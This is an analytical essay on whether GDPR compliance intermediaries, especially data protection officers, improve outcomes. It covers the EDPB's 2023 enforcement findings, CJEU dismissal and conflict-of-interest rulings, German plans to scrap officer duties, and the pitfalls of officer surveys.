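# Whether compliance intermediaries improved outcomes under the GDPR, and what that predicts for AI rules

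## What compliance intermediaries are, and how to tell whether they work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gave individuals rights and organisations duties, and it created a great deal of work for compliance intermediaries. These are people or firms, other than the regulator, that advise, equip, check or certify a regulated organisation, such as data protection officers, privacy consultants, sellers of consent software and certifiers. Scholars disagree about whether they make people's data safer or mainly produce paperwork. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because legislators have given similar intermediaries a large part in newer AI rules.

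### The GDPR in brief

The law covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. Article 4 of EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the official consolidated text, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, location records and online identifiers. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, such as a gym with a membership list. One that handles data on the controller's behalf is a processor, such as the cloud company that stores the gym's list. The law also covers firms outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

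Under the principles in Article 5, controllers must have a lawful basis for using data, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it once it has served its purpose. The article's second paragraph makes the controller responsible for all this and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". Lawyers call this accountability. A firm is still in breach if it handles its customers' data properly but cannot show that it does, so every controller needs evidence. Much of that evidence is written. The best-known example is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an analysis of risks to people that a controller must complete before it starts high-risk processing.

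Each member state has at least one data protection authority, a public regulator that monitors and enforces the law on its territory. These authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance. An authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the basic principles. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for organisational failings, such as not appointing a required officer or skipping an impact assessment.

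### Why the law needs go-betweens

No authority can inspect more than a small fraction of the organisations it supervises. Every employer holds staff records and most shops keep customer lists, so the law covers millions of organisations. Misuse of data also usually happens inside systems that outsiders cannot see.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary (I) to the usual two-party model of regulation, in which a regulator (R) wants to change the behaviour of a target (T). Influence then runs from R through I to T. The regulator brings in the intermediary because it has something the regulator lacks, which may be staff and access, expertise, independence, or standing with the people it deals with. Few intermediaries have all of these. An in-house data protection officer has excellent access to the firm but limited independence from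 it, while an outside certifier has less access and more independence.

The model also helps locate failures. A target that pays its intermediary and can threaten to hire another may come to dominate it, which Abbott and colleagues call capture. Intermediaries also have their own interests. Inspection firms, for example, prefer desk checks, which are cheaper and more consistent than visits, so they press regulators for requirements that documents can satisfy. In a companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress how much depends on who selects intermediaries and how.

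Under the GDPR the intermediaries fall into four groups:

| Kind | What they do | Examples | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Interpret the law and recommend what to do | Data protection officers, consultants, law firms | The organisation they advise, through a salary or fee |
| Suppliers | Sell tools that carry out a legal duty | Consent management platforms, which run a website's cookie banner and record the visitor's choice | The organisation that uses the tool |
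| Certifiers | Attest that an organisation or service meets a published standard | Certification bodies, and the monitoring bodies that police industry codes of conduct | The organisation that wants the certificate or has joined the code |
| Auditors | Examine what an organisation does and report on it | Auditors whom a controller sends to check a processor | The audited organisation or its business customer |

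The types of intermediary overlap. A data protection officer (DPO), whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint, both advises the firm and monitors it, with some legal protection against interference. Auditors play a smaller part than in finance because the GDPR contains no general duty to hire one. In most of these arrangements, the firm pays the intermediary. The people whose data are at stake do not choose or pay the intermediary, and the data protection authority usually does not either.

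### Two expectations

The optimistic expectation comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which is based on interviews with corporate privacy chiefs whom others in the field recognised as leaders. These officers described legal rules as a minimum, and several of the Americans described themselves as stewards of data, responsible to consumers as well as to the firm. On this view, vague law gives a capable officer with standing in the company the chance to fill the gaps with something better than the law requires. The interviews show what strong officers say they can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about the typical officer, because the interviewees were chosen for their reputation and were describing their own work.

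*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the pessimistic expectation. It borrows a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed to explain why workplace discrimination in the United States persisted for fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. In Edelman's account, when a law's central terms are vague, company lawyers and personnel managers have to decide what it means in practice, and they tend to frame it as a risk of lawsuits against the employer. To reduce that risk, they set up policies, training courses, complaint procedures and diversity offices. These spread from firm to firm, and disputes come to focus on whether the procedures exist. Judges at first only mention the procedures, later treat them as relevant evidence, and in the end some accept their mere presence as proof that the employer did not discriminate. Edelman uses the term "symbolic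 compliance" for structures like these, which look like obedience to the law whether or not the employer obeys it.

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. The GDPR requires data protection "by design" without making clear what that involves, and it gives weight to records and impact assessments, which a firm can produce without changing a product. He interviewed privacy staff, lawyers, engineers and software vendors, surveyed vendors, and attended industry conferences and webinars. A deputy general counsel told him that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines and lawsuits, than with risks to individuals. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Waldman called such measures "really just window dressing" in an interview for Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019).

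Waldman's evidence has limits too. He recruited many interviewees at conferences, most of his company material is American, and the Google interview took place in April 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. He also concedes that the same structures can do good where a company takes them seriously, and that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers. He later took a harsher view, telling the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview for TeachPrivacy that better conditions could not rescue internal privacy programmes. He said the approach itself is flawed because the professionals work inside corporate structures that co-opt them. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, drew on dozens of further interviews with engineers and privacy staff. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, the book explains how well-meaning staff end up serving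 their employers' demand for data.

Both sides would expect the GDPR to produce more officers, policies and assessments. They disagree about what happens to the data afterwards, and interviews with professionals are a poor way to find that out.

### Documents, behaviour and harm

Evidence about an intermediary can exist at three levels. For example, a hospital might hire a consultant before giving a network of clinics access to its patient records.

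- Documents: the hospital now has an impact assessment, a policy on access and a register of who receives the data.
- Behaviour: the hospital changes how it handles the records, for instance by blocking staff from opening the files of patients they do not treat.
- Harm: fewer patients suffer because someone read, leaked or misused their records.

Only the second and third are outcomes, meaning changes in what happens to people or their data. Documents without any such change are paper compliance. They can still be useful, because a hospital that has never listed its databases will struggle to secure them, and an authority investigating a complaint needs records to examine. But counting documents cannot show whether the optimistic or the pessimistic expectation is right, since both predict that the count will rise.

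Researchers often stop at the first level because documents are easy to find. To measure behaviour, someone has to scan websites, send test requests or get inside the organisation. Harm is even harder to measure. Identity fraud, for example, may surface years after a leak, and the victim rarely learns which company lost the data.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A researcher who compares the breaches reported by firms with and without a data protection officer can reach the wrong conclusion about whether officers prevent breaches. The following invented example shows how.

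Firm A has an officer and suffers 10 breaches a year. The officer has trained staff to recognise them, so the firm detects 80%. Firm B has no officer and suffers 15, but detects only 30%. Both report everything they detect. The number of reports is the number of breaches multiplied by the detection rate:

- Firm A: 10 × 0.8 = 8 reports
- Firm B: 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 reports, on average

Firm A has a third fewer breaches than firm B but files 78% more reports, so using reports to measure safety would make it look as if the officer had made things worse. The reports leave out undetected breaches, of which firm B has 10.5 a year and firm A has 2. Reports would rank the two firms correctly only if firm B detected more than 53% of its 15 breaches, and so filed more than firm A's 8 reports. Any intermediary whose job includes finding problems will affect both how many problems occur and how many are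 reported. A fall in reports may therefore mean fewer breaches or less effort to find them.

Even if every violation were detected, comparing firms that have an intermediary with firms that don't could be misleading, because the two groups differ before the intermediary arrives. This selection effect can make intermediaries look worse or better than they are. The GDPR requires data protection officers where data processing is most sensitive or extensive, so the firms that must appoint one are riskier to begin with. Other firms appoint one voluntarily because their managers already care about privacy, and those firms would probably have done well anyway.

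RSM's *Impact of the GDPR on Cyber Security Outcomes* (2020), a study for the British government, includes a survey of UK organisations. Among those that processed personal data, 53% had completed an impact assessment and 16% had suffered a disruptive security incident in the previous three years. Among those that did not process personal data, the figures were 40% and 9%. If the assessments had no effect and half of all organisations processed personal data, organisations with an assessment would still have an incident rate of about 13.0%, against 12.1% for the rest, because more of them handle personal data. That gap is small, but it would make assessments look harmful, and a stronger link between risk and the use of an intermediary would widen it.

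Incidents can also lead firms to hire intermediaries. RSM found that organisations that had been through an incident were more likely to have improved their security since. In data from a single point in time, a firm that hired a consultant after a leak will look like a firm whose consultant failed to prevent one.

Researchers can reduce selection bias by following the same firms before and after they take on an intermediary, and comparing the change with that at similar firms that did not. Assigning intermediaries at random removes selection bias altogether. To avoid detection bias, researchers also need a measure that does not rely on the intermediary, such as an outside scan of a website.

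### What the GDPR changed overall

Research on the GDPR as a whole gives a sense of how large an effect intermediaries could have contributed to. CNIL, the French data protection authority, observes in *The economic impact of GDPR* that most economic studies concentrated on costs and did not adequately capture benefits to businesses or individuals. Two studies, one on security and one on online tracking, come closer to addressing whether the law improved protection.

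RSM's security study drew on 1,233 survey responses and 67 follow-up interviews. It measured security practices, despite the word "outcomes" in its title, using a list of technical and organisational measures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Most organisations said they had improved over three years, and 82% credited the GDPR for the changes at least to a small extent, while 23% named its introduction as the most important factor. The law also seems to have created jobs for advisers, since 77% of organisations with data protection specialists had added at least one such role in that period.

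Respondents also reported drawbacks. Half said the GDPR had made staff excessively cautious in handling data, and 36% said the focus on data protection had been to the detriment of other parts of cyber security. All these figures are self-reports, many of them from the people responsible for the work; a third of those who answered the staff survey were IT or security professionals. The survey also had no comparison group outside the GDPR's reach. It is decent evidence that organisations changed what they do, or believe they did, but it cannot show whether fewer people came to harm.

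The tracking study has a stronger design. Trackers are pieces of software on a website that collect data about visitors, often across many sites, for advertising, analytics or other purposes. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted them at 294 online publishers over 32 months, from May 2017 to December 2019. They used a method known as difference-in-differences:

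effect = (change at publishers subject to the GDPR) − (change at publishers not subject to it)

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups, along with any trend they share. It works only if tracking would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. Tracking rose in both groups, but by about four fewer trackers per publisher, or 14.79%, under the GDPR. The relative reduction was clearest for trackers that collect and share personal data. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025), a summary, reports that reduction as 2.2 per publisher. The effect on advertising trackers was limited.

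The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version by Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2021), *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, used 718 websites and a different comparison group and found about 9% fewer trackers. But its data began only in April 2018, when many sites may already have been preparing for the law, whereas the later version has a full year of data from before the law took effect. Lukic and colleagues also list three studies by other teams in which tracking fell at first and then grew again. Those findings are compatible with their own, since tracking can grow but still do so more slowly than it would have without the law. One bias probably makes the GDPR's effect look smaller than it was, because publishers outside the EU must follow the law for their European visitors and some may have cut tracking for everyone.

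This evidence comes from an outside measure of behaviour that compliance officers could not make look better, but it does not show who caused the change. The four-tracker gap combines the effects of officers, lawyers, consent software and publishers' own fear of fines, and the study did not record which publishers used which intermediary. Miller reports that the number of trackers dropped after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019 and then rebounded, which hints at the part enforcement played.

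## Data protection officers as regulators found them

Bamberger and Mulligan's hopeful account of privacy officers described people with standing in their companies. The GDPR tries to give every data protection officer some of that standing by law. German law had required many companies to appoint an officer since the 1970s, but many other member states had no such duty before the GDPR. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports on a Europe-wide inspection of officers' position at work. It cites industry research finding that more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had registered an officer by 2023.

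### What Articles 37 to 39 require

Article 37 obliges an organisation to appoint an officer in three situations:

- It is a public authority or body, other than a court acting as a court.
- Its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, as an advertising network's do.
- Its core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions.

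A private hospital therefore needs an officer, but a bakery that keeps staff records does not. Organisations that don't need an officer may still appoint one. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and can be an employee or an outside contractor. Several organisations can share one officer if each can easily reach that person.

Article 39 sets the officer's minimum tasks. The officer informs and advises the organisation and its staff about their duties, and monitors whether they comply, which includes training and internal audits. The officer also advises on impact assessments when asked and monitors how the organisation carries them out. The officer cooperates with the data protection authority and serves as its contact point, so the same person advises the organisation and answers the authority's questions.

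Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and to provide the resources the job needs. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and may have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interest.

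These articles give the officer no power to stop a project. Management decides, and the organisation remains liable for the decision. If a retailer's officer warns in writing against tracking customers' phones and the board goes ahead anyway, the officer has done their job and the authority can fine the retailer. The organisation is also liable if it breaks the rules on officers. Because officers cannot overrule management, their influence depends on having time, access to the people who decide, and freedom to disagree with them.

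### The 2023 inspection

During 2023, twenty-five data protection authorities, including the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions), examined whether officers had these things. They contacted 42,875 organisations and 19,087 officers, and received 15,108 completed questionnaires from organisations and 2,382 from officers. Most authorities used a common questionnaire with fixed answers, translated into 24 languages. Poland's authority relied on investigations it had already begun, so it is not included in the statistics.

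For each question the EDPB calculated a percentage for every authority. The table gives the median, or middle value, of those national percentages.

| What respondents reported about the officer | Median | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|---|
| Informs and advises on data protection duties | 96.51% | A compulsory task |
| Monitors the performance of impact assessments | 69.66% | A compulsory task |
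| Works full time | 45.82% | No minimum hours, but sufficient resources |
| Serves several organisations | 33.97% | Allowed if each can easily reach the officer |
| Reports to top management only once or twice a year | 45.64% | Direct reporting, with no set frequency |
| Takes part in decisions about processing | 17% | No conflict of interest |

The figure for impact assessments is the most troubling of these, because an assessment that nobody monitors may miss the risks it is meant to catch. In the lowest-scoring country, only 31.38% of respondents said the officer monitored them. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, since an organisation that has never needed an assessment has nothing to monitor, and the questionnaire could not separate those cases. Some officers were also too involved. On average, 36.1% of respondents said their officer drafted or carried out the assessments, and an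 officer who then monitors those assessments is checking their own work. Another 20.4% said they had made the officer responsible for the lawfulness of the processing, although the GDPR gives that responsibility to the controller.

Many authorities also reported that officers lacked resources. Officers without a deputy had nobody to cover for them when they fell ill or resigned, and one authority warned that an officer whose budget the employer controls may hesitate to criticise the employer. Several authorities were concerned about external officers who had too many clients to give each one proper attention. The inspection did not establish how many clients are too many. The risk is greatest where consultancies compete on price, because a low fee pays for few hours of work.

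Data protection officers often lacked the direct reporting line to top management that Article 38 requires. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to top management. Three authorities found officers who reported to a lower level. Natalija Bitiukova, IKEA's data protection officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it was difficult to see how officers without access to top management could do their job effectively.

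Up to 15 authorities saw likely conflicts of interest or risks to officers' independence. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said the officer belonged to the highest management, which may mean, for example, that a finance director also monitors how the finance department uses data. One authority found law firms that served as a client's external officer and were also asked to defend that client in court over data protection. Another found one external officer acting for both a controller and its processor, even though the controller has to supervise the processor.

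The EDPB nevertheless called the overall results encouraging. According to its press release on *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), most officers who replied said they had the necessary skills, regular training and clearly defined tasks. Most also said they had the means to do their work and received no instructions on how to do it. Organisations consulted them in most cases and followed their opinions "quite well". Ten authorities judged their national results positive or satisfactory overall. The authorities of Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland and Greece judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. Portugal's authority found reasonable awareness of the rules but a significant deficit in compliance.

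### Who answered, and to whom

Organisations supplied 86% of the replies, so most of the evidence about officers comes from their employers. Those employers were answering a regulator that could open an investigation. Phil Lee, who runs the consultancy Digiphile, told the IAPP that the organisations had an obvious incentive to present their compliance in the best possible light. He also saw a risk of response bias, because 72% of the recipients did not reply. About 35% of the organisations answered, but only 12% of the officers did. Part of that difference may be because officers with several clients filled in one questionnaire for all of them.

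The inspection allows a rough test of whether fear of the regulator influenced the answers. Some authorities, including those of Austria, France and Sweden, questioned a few organisations in formal investigations, while others, including those of Belgium, Portugal and Spain, sent the questionnaire to many recipients. The EDPB noted that answers on compliance were generally more positive in the formal investigations than in the anonymous mass surveys. Organisations may well have been more careful about what they admitted when investigators knew who they were.

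The results may also reflect which organisations the authorities investigated, because they did not choose them at random. Austria's authority approached eleven banks, which may treat their data protection officers better than the average firm does. The questionnaire had no questions about an organisation's size or the kind of data it handled, so nobody can use the answers to compare organisations that are similar in those respects.

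Some of the answers are hard to believe. Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations admitted that they had failed to appoint a compulsory officer, and the EDPB considered it highly unlikely that this was the true number. Ireland's authority alone had identified 77 potentially non-compliant public bodies in a 2020 assessment. Depending on the country, between zero and 4.35% of respondents reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. Here, too, most respondents were employers, and officers themselves are a better source on the pressure they face.

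There is also a problem with reading the medians as facts about Europe's officers. One authority collected 10,257 replies and another only 10, yet each contributes a single percentage to the calculation. Suppose that three authorities ask whether officers work full time:

- Authority A: 9 of 10 respondents say yes, or 90%
- Authority B: 50 of 100 say yes, or 50%
- Authority C: 2,000 of 10,000 say yes, or 20%

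The median of the three percentages is 50%, but only 2,059 of the 10,110 respondents, about 20%, said yes. The EDPB used the median so that one large survey would not dominate the result, which is reasonable for comparing countries. The 45.82% figure is therefore the result for a country in the middle of the ranking, and the share of all European officers who work full time could be quite different.

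The biases in who replied and what they were willing to admit probably make officers' position look better than it is, so the negative findings are more credible than the positive ones. An employer has a reason to say it follows its officer's advice, but little reason to claim falsely that a reporting line is missing.

More fundamentally, the inspection measured officers' working conditions, not their effects on documents, behaviour or harm, the three levels of evidence. An officer with a full-time post and a monthly meeting with the chief executive is better placed to protect people's data, but may still achieve nothing. The closest the inspection came to measuring behaviour was a question about whether organisations followed their officers' advice. Respondents in Ireland, Latvia, Malta and the EU institutions indicated that organisations generally did, but the question did not cover what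 the officers had advised. The advice could have been to update a privacy notice, which changes a document, or to delete old records, which changes what happens to people's data. The inspection also had no comparison group of organisations without an officer, so it cannot show whether having one reduced the risk to anybody.

### Dismissal, conflicts and the X-FAB ruling

The law has to protect officers from angry employers without making it impossible to remove bad ones. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) address that tension. Both cases came from Germany, where an employer that is legally required to have an officer needs just cause to remove them. The GDPR itself bans only dismissing officers for performing their tasks. In *Leistritz*, decided in June 2022, the Court accepted that a member state may give officers more protection than this. It also held that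 the GDPR's own protection covers outside contractors as well as employees.

The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned an employee known as FC, who had worked for the company since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies also made him their data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017, at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia, and repeated the dismissal on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. FC sued to keep the position and won in two courts. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both posts, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU for guidance.

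The Court confirmed that Germany may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks. But it held that national law may not prevent the dismissal of an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities, fails to carry out the tasks properly, or cannot act independently because of a conflict of interest. Such protection would defeat its own purpose, since the GDPR protects officers only to keep their work independent.

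The Court held that data protection officers may have other duties, but not ones that lead them to decide the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because they must review those decisions independently and cannot do so if they made them. *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the test applies case by case and considers all relevant circumstances, such as the organisation's structure, so a job title alone does not settle the matter. *Two hats, many clashes*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, lists the chief operating officer and the chief technology officer as common examples of people who should not also be the data protection officer. A chief technology officer who held both roles might choose a system for monitoring staff laptops and then have to judge whether that choice was lawful.

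The CJEU left the decision in FC's case to the German courts. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court upheld the removal, finding that the two posts are typically incompatible because a works council decides for itself which employee data to request and how to use them.

Under this test, the 17% median for officers who take part in decisions about processing looks serious. Some may only have advised on the decisions, which is their job, but any who helped make them have a conflict of interest. Drafting an impact assessment is harder to classify, because the officer describes a decision without necessarily making it, but then reviews their own text.

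German courts are still deciding how far the law protects data protection officers. *LAG München* (Albrecht, 2026) describes a judgment of 16 September 2026 by Munich's regional labour court. The court held that a company could remove its officer because she had not taken part in an impact assessment and had not told it what she was doing in the role, but could not end her employment without notice for the same failings. An officer's independence therefore protects her judgement, but she can still lose the post if she does not cooperate.

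Authorities have fined organisations whose data protection officers had conflicts of interest, though the fines were not often large. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its officer also headed the department for compliance, risk management and audit. In September 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group, whose officer was supervising two companies that processed data on the subsidiary's behalf while also serving as their managing director. The authority had warned the subsidiary the year before, and fined it after checking again and finding that the conflict remained.

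Most enforcement of the rules on officers has been milder. According to the EDPB, France's authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer in May 2022. Slovenia's authority found that roughly 520 public bodies had not told it who their officers were, and imposed no sanctions once they did. Authorities in some countries cannot fine public bodies, although every public body except the courts must appoint an officer. The Dutch authority mentioned the officer's position in several fines, but mostly as an aggravating circumstance or a secondary finding. The inspection did prompt more action. Croatia's authority alone opened 417 enforcement actions, and nine other authorities had begun, continued or planned formal investigations.

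### Plans to require fewer officers

The EDPB wanted organisations to strengthen the role of data protection officers, but the German government now wants fewer organisations to need one. Germany has its own rules on who must appoint an officer, in addition to Article 37. A private organisation must appoint one if it generally has at least 20 people (ten until 2019) constantly working on automated processing of personal data. Regardless of headcount, the duty also covers firms whose processing requires an impact assessment, and firms that process personal data commercially to transfer them or for market or opinion research.

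A draft law from the interior ministry, dated 27 November 2026, would abolish all of these extra duties from 1 January 2028. De lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), an article on a German data protection law blog, points out that the change is in a bill about administrative procedure and that the ministry's announcement did not mention it. DataGuidance's *Germany* reports that in March 2024 parliamentary committees had already recommended repealing the German duty. The new proposal is still a ministry draft, so companies must follow the existing rules for now.

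Article 37 would still apply, but firms outside the public sector would have to decide whether their monitoring or use of sensitive data was "large scale", which the GDPR does not define by a number. Germany's special protection against dismissal would narrow to officers whom EU law requires, and the draft has no transitional rule for those already in post. Firms could still appoint an officer voluntarily, but would then have to follow Articles 37 to 39 in full.

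The duty to appoint an officer under Article 37 remains in force at EU level, but Germany is pressing for a wider change. In March 2026 the German government submitted its *German comments* (2026) on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules, to the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. Germany wants to take small and medium-sized firms, low-risk processing and certain non-commercial activities out of the GDPR altogether, as far as the EU treaties and international law allow. They would then be exempt from every GDPR duty, including the duty to appoint an officer. Germany's governing parties repeated the aim in July 2026. In 2023, 99.3% of German companies counted as small or medium-sized, according to Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026). The exemption does not appear in the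 plan for reforming data protection supervision that the cabinet adopted on 2 December, according to Dachwitz's *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026). The government has announced a reform of the federal data protection act for 2027.

The government presents the end of the German duty as a cut in bureaucracy. Business groups have campaigned for broadly similar relief. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks for fewer documentation and reporting duties for companies of all sizes in *Bürokratieabbau und Entlastung der Unternehmen bei Einhaltung der Datenschutzvorschriften* (2026), its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, but does not single out officers. The 20-person rule is open to reasonable criticism. A sales office where 25 people use a customer database needs an officer, while a firm of eight that handles far more delicate data may not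 need one. The EDPB's findings also suggest that some officers have too little time or access to do much, and paying for an officer in name only is a poor use of a small firm's money.

Opponents reply that firms would have the same duties without an adviser to help meet them. The blog De lege data stresses that companies would still have to keep records, assess risks, report breaches and answer people's requests, and predicts that many managers will wrongly conclude that without an officer they needn't worry about data protection. Inside Privacy's *German Government Proposes GDPR Reform to Shift Responsibility to Manufacturers* reports that the conference of German data protection authorities also opposes abolishing company officers. So does the officers' professional association, the BvD, which has an obvious interest. Its lobbying register entry, *Novellierung BDSG mit Blick auf Datenschutzbeauftragte*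 (2025), gives its aim as protecting officers' interests, particularly over their appointment and position.

Critics of the broader exemption argue that the law should go by risk instead of size. Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, told Dachwitz that a craft business with a few harmless records and a small health company with masses of highly sensitive data can both count as small or medium-sized. This is a strong argument against exempting firms by size, but it is a poor defense of Germany's 20-person rule, which also goes by size. It is a much better defense of the duty for firms whose processing requires an impact assessment, which already depends on risk and which the draft would also abolish. A government that wanted only to spare low-risk firms could drop the 20-person rule and keep the impact-assessment duty.

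The German draft, if it becomes law, would allow a better test than the EDPB's inspection, which cannot settle the dispute. On 1 January 2028 one group of firms would lose the duty to appoint a data protection officer, while firms covered by Article 37 would keep it. Researchers could measure both groups before and after that date, for example by sending requests for personal data and recording how many get a full answer on time. They would need to follow every firm that lost the duty, including those that kept their officer, to avoid a selection effect.

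## What data protection officers can change inside a company

Two surveys from January 2024 come closer than the EDPB's inspection to showing what companies do differently because of their officers, but they give very different impressions. One is by noyb, a Vienna campaign group that files GDPR complaints against companies. The other was carried out for the French labour ministry, and the data protection authority CNIL later analysed the results.

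### Pressure from sales, advantages in tenders

The *DPO survey* (noyb, 2024) collected 2,173 responses from data protection officers and other privacy professionals and kept 1,048. Of these respondents, 74.4% said that an authority inspecting an average company would surely find relevant violations. Pressure to limit compliance came from sales and marketing for 46.9% of respondents and from top management for 32.3%. About 70% wanted authorities to enforce the law more.

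The French officers were more positive. CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) combines ten interviews with a survey of 3,625 officers by AFPA, a public training agency. Some 42% of the officers surveyed said their presence helped the company win tenders, rising to 50% among those the company regularly consulted. A named officer reassures business customers that a bidder will handle their data properly. Officers also thought they helped the company avoid fines and breaches and delete data it did not need.

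CNIL used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a set of answers varies most, to see who reported such benefits. The two dimensions were the size of the company and whether it treated compliance as an opportunity or a constraint. Officers reported more benefits in large companies, and also in companies that treated compliance as an opportunity. The two dimensions were largely separate. CNIL's figures imply that about 57% of officers in small companies and 61% of those in big ones worked where compliance was treated as an opportunity.

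The study's most striking numbers each come from a single officer's anecdote. At one company, the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5% after training on phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or data. One company's chances of winning tenders rose by half after it adopted a strategy built on compliance. A company with €150 million in revenue saved €400,000 in server costs. The officers' professional association nominated all ten interviewees, and it had little reason to pick people without successes to report. The phishing figure does at least measure behaviour, but click rates also depend on how convincing the test message is, and an IT department could have run the same training without a data protection officer.

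Most of the benefits CNIL counted go to the company. A firm that wins a contract because it has a data protection officer has not necessarily made anyone's data safer, and it could win the same contract with an officer who has only an hour a week for the job.

### Who answered, and about what

Both organisations have since run further surveys. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) covers professionals' workload and which duties they consider useful. CNIL's *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA* (2026) covers officers' resources and their role in AI projects.

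| Survey | Answers analysed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| noyb, January 2024 | 1,048 of 2,173 | Privacy professionals reached through noyb's own channels |
| AFPA and CNIL, January 2024 | 3,625 | French data protection officers |
| noyb, July 2025 | 510 of 1,190 | Recruited in the same way, mostly from organisations with at least 500 employees |
| CNIL, November 2025 | 2,390 | French officers; 41% of those employed in-house worked in organisations with fewer than 250 employees |

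People who follow a privacy campaign group are probably more critical of companies than the average officer. They also have a professional interest in enforcement, since employers need them more when authorities issue fines. The question about violations concerned an average company, so the answers reflect opinions about other firms as well as respondents' experience of their own. The 74.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many companies break the law. The figures on pressure do show a real problem, since roughly 490 people told noyb that sales or marketing staff had pushed to limit compliance, but nobody knows how common this is among officers who don't read noyb's newsletter.

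CNIL's samples are larger but also voluntary. It notified about 38,000 officers of its November 2025 survey, and roughly 6% answered. It considers the results representative, partly because the respondents resembled the previous year's in age, training, region and type of employer. But that similarity does not show that respondents resemble the officers who ignored both surveys, who may well be the busiest or the least committed.

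The study of economic benefits has a further problem, which is that officers were judging the value of their own posts. Nobody checked their answers against tender results or breach records. CNIL describes officers as an investment, because the companies that spend most on them report the most benefits. A selection effect could produce the same pattern. In the following invented example, funding an officer properly makes no difference at all:

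- 100 companies are willing to comply. Of these, 70 fund their officer well, and 60% see benefits whether they do so or not.
- 100 companies are reluctant. Of these, 20 fund their officer well, and 30% see benefits whether they do so or not.

Of the 90 companies with a well-funded officer, 48 (53%) see benefits, compared with 42 (38%) of the other 110. The officers caused none of this 15-percentage-point gap. Real officers probably do have some effect, but CNIL's data cannot separate it from the effect of working for a willing company.

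The surveys conflict less than they first appear to. CNIL found that 42% of officers worked in companies that saw compliance as a constraint, and that these officers more often struggled to do their job. Their companies may resemble the ones noyb's respondents described. The other 58% worked in companies closer to those where Bamberger and Mulligan found their admired privacy chiefs.

### How advice reaches the engineers

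When a data protection officer advises that a company must delete a former customer's data, nothing changes for the customer until an engineer removes the records from the live database and the backups. Several small interview studies have looked at what happens between the advice and the deletion.

*Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (Klymenko, Elahidoost and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 16 privacy professionals, three of them data protection officers. It describes officers as "go-betweens" who connect the law with engineering, though the connection is often indirect. One privacy engineer at a large American media company took direction from an engineering manager and did not work directly with the lawyers. The head of the technical department asked the lawyers questions, and compliance decisions came from "a couple levels above". Legal advice in such a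 company passes through several managers, any of whom can weaken or delay it.

A second paper, *Identifying Practical Challenges in the Implementation of Technical Measures* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2023), added a survey of 25 professionals to the same interviews. Of the 23 who answered, 14 disagreed that they rarely dealt with colleagues from the other side (lawyers for engineers, engineers for lawyers). But 16 of 23 thought the other side lacked knowledge of their field. So people in this small group met often enough but did not understand each other well. Interviewees also said that companies had no incentive to do more than the bare minimum.

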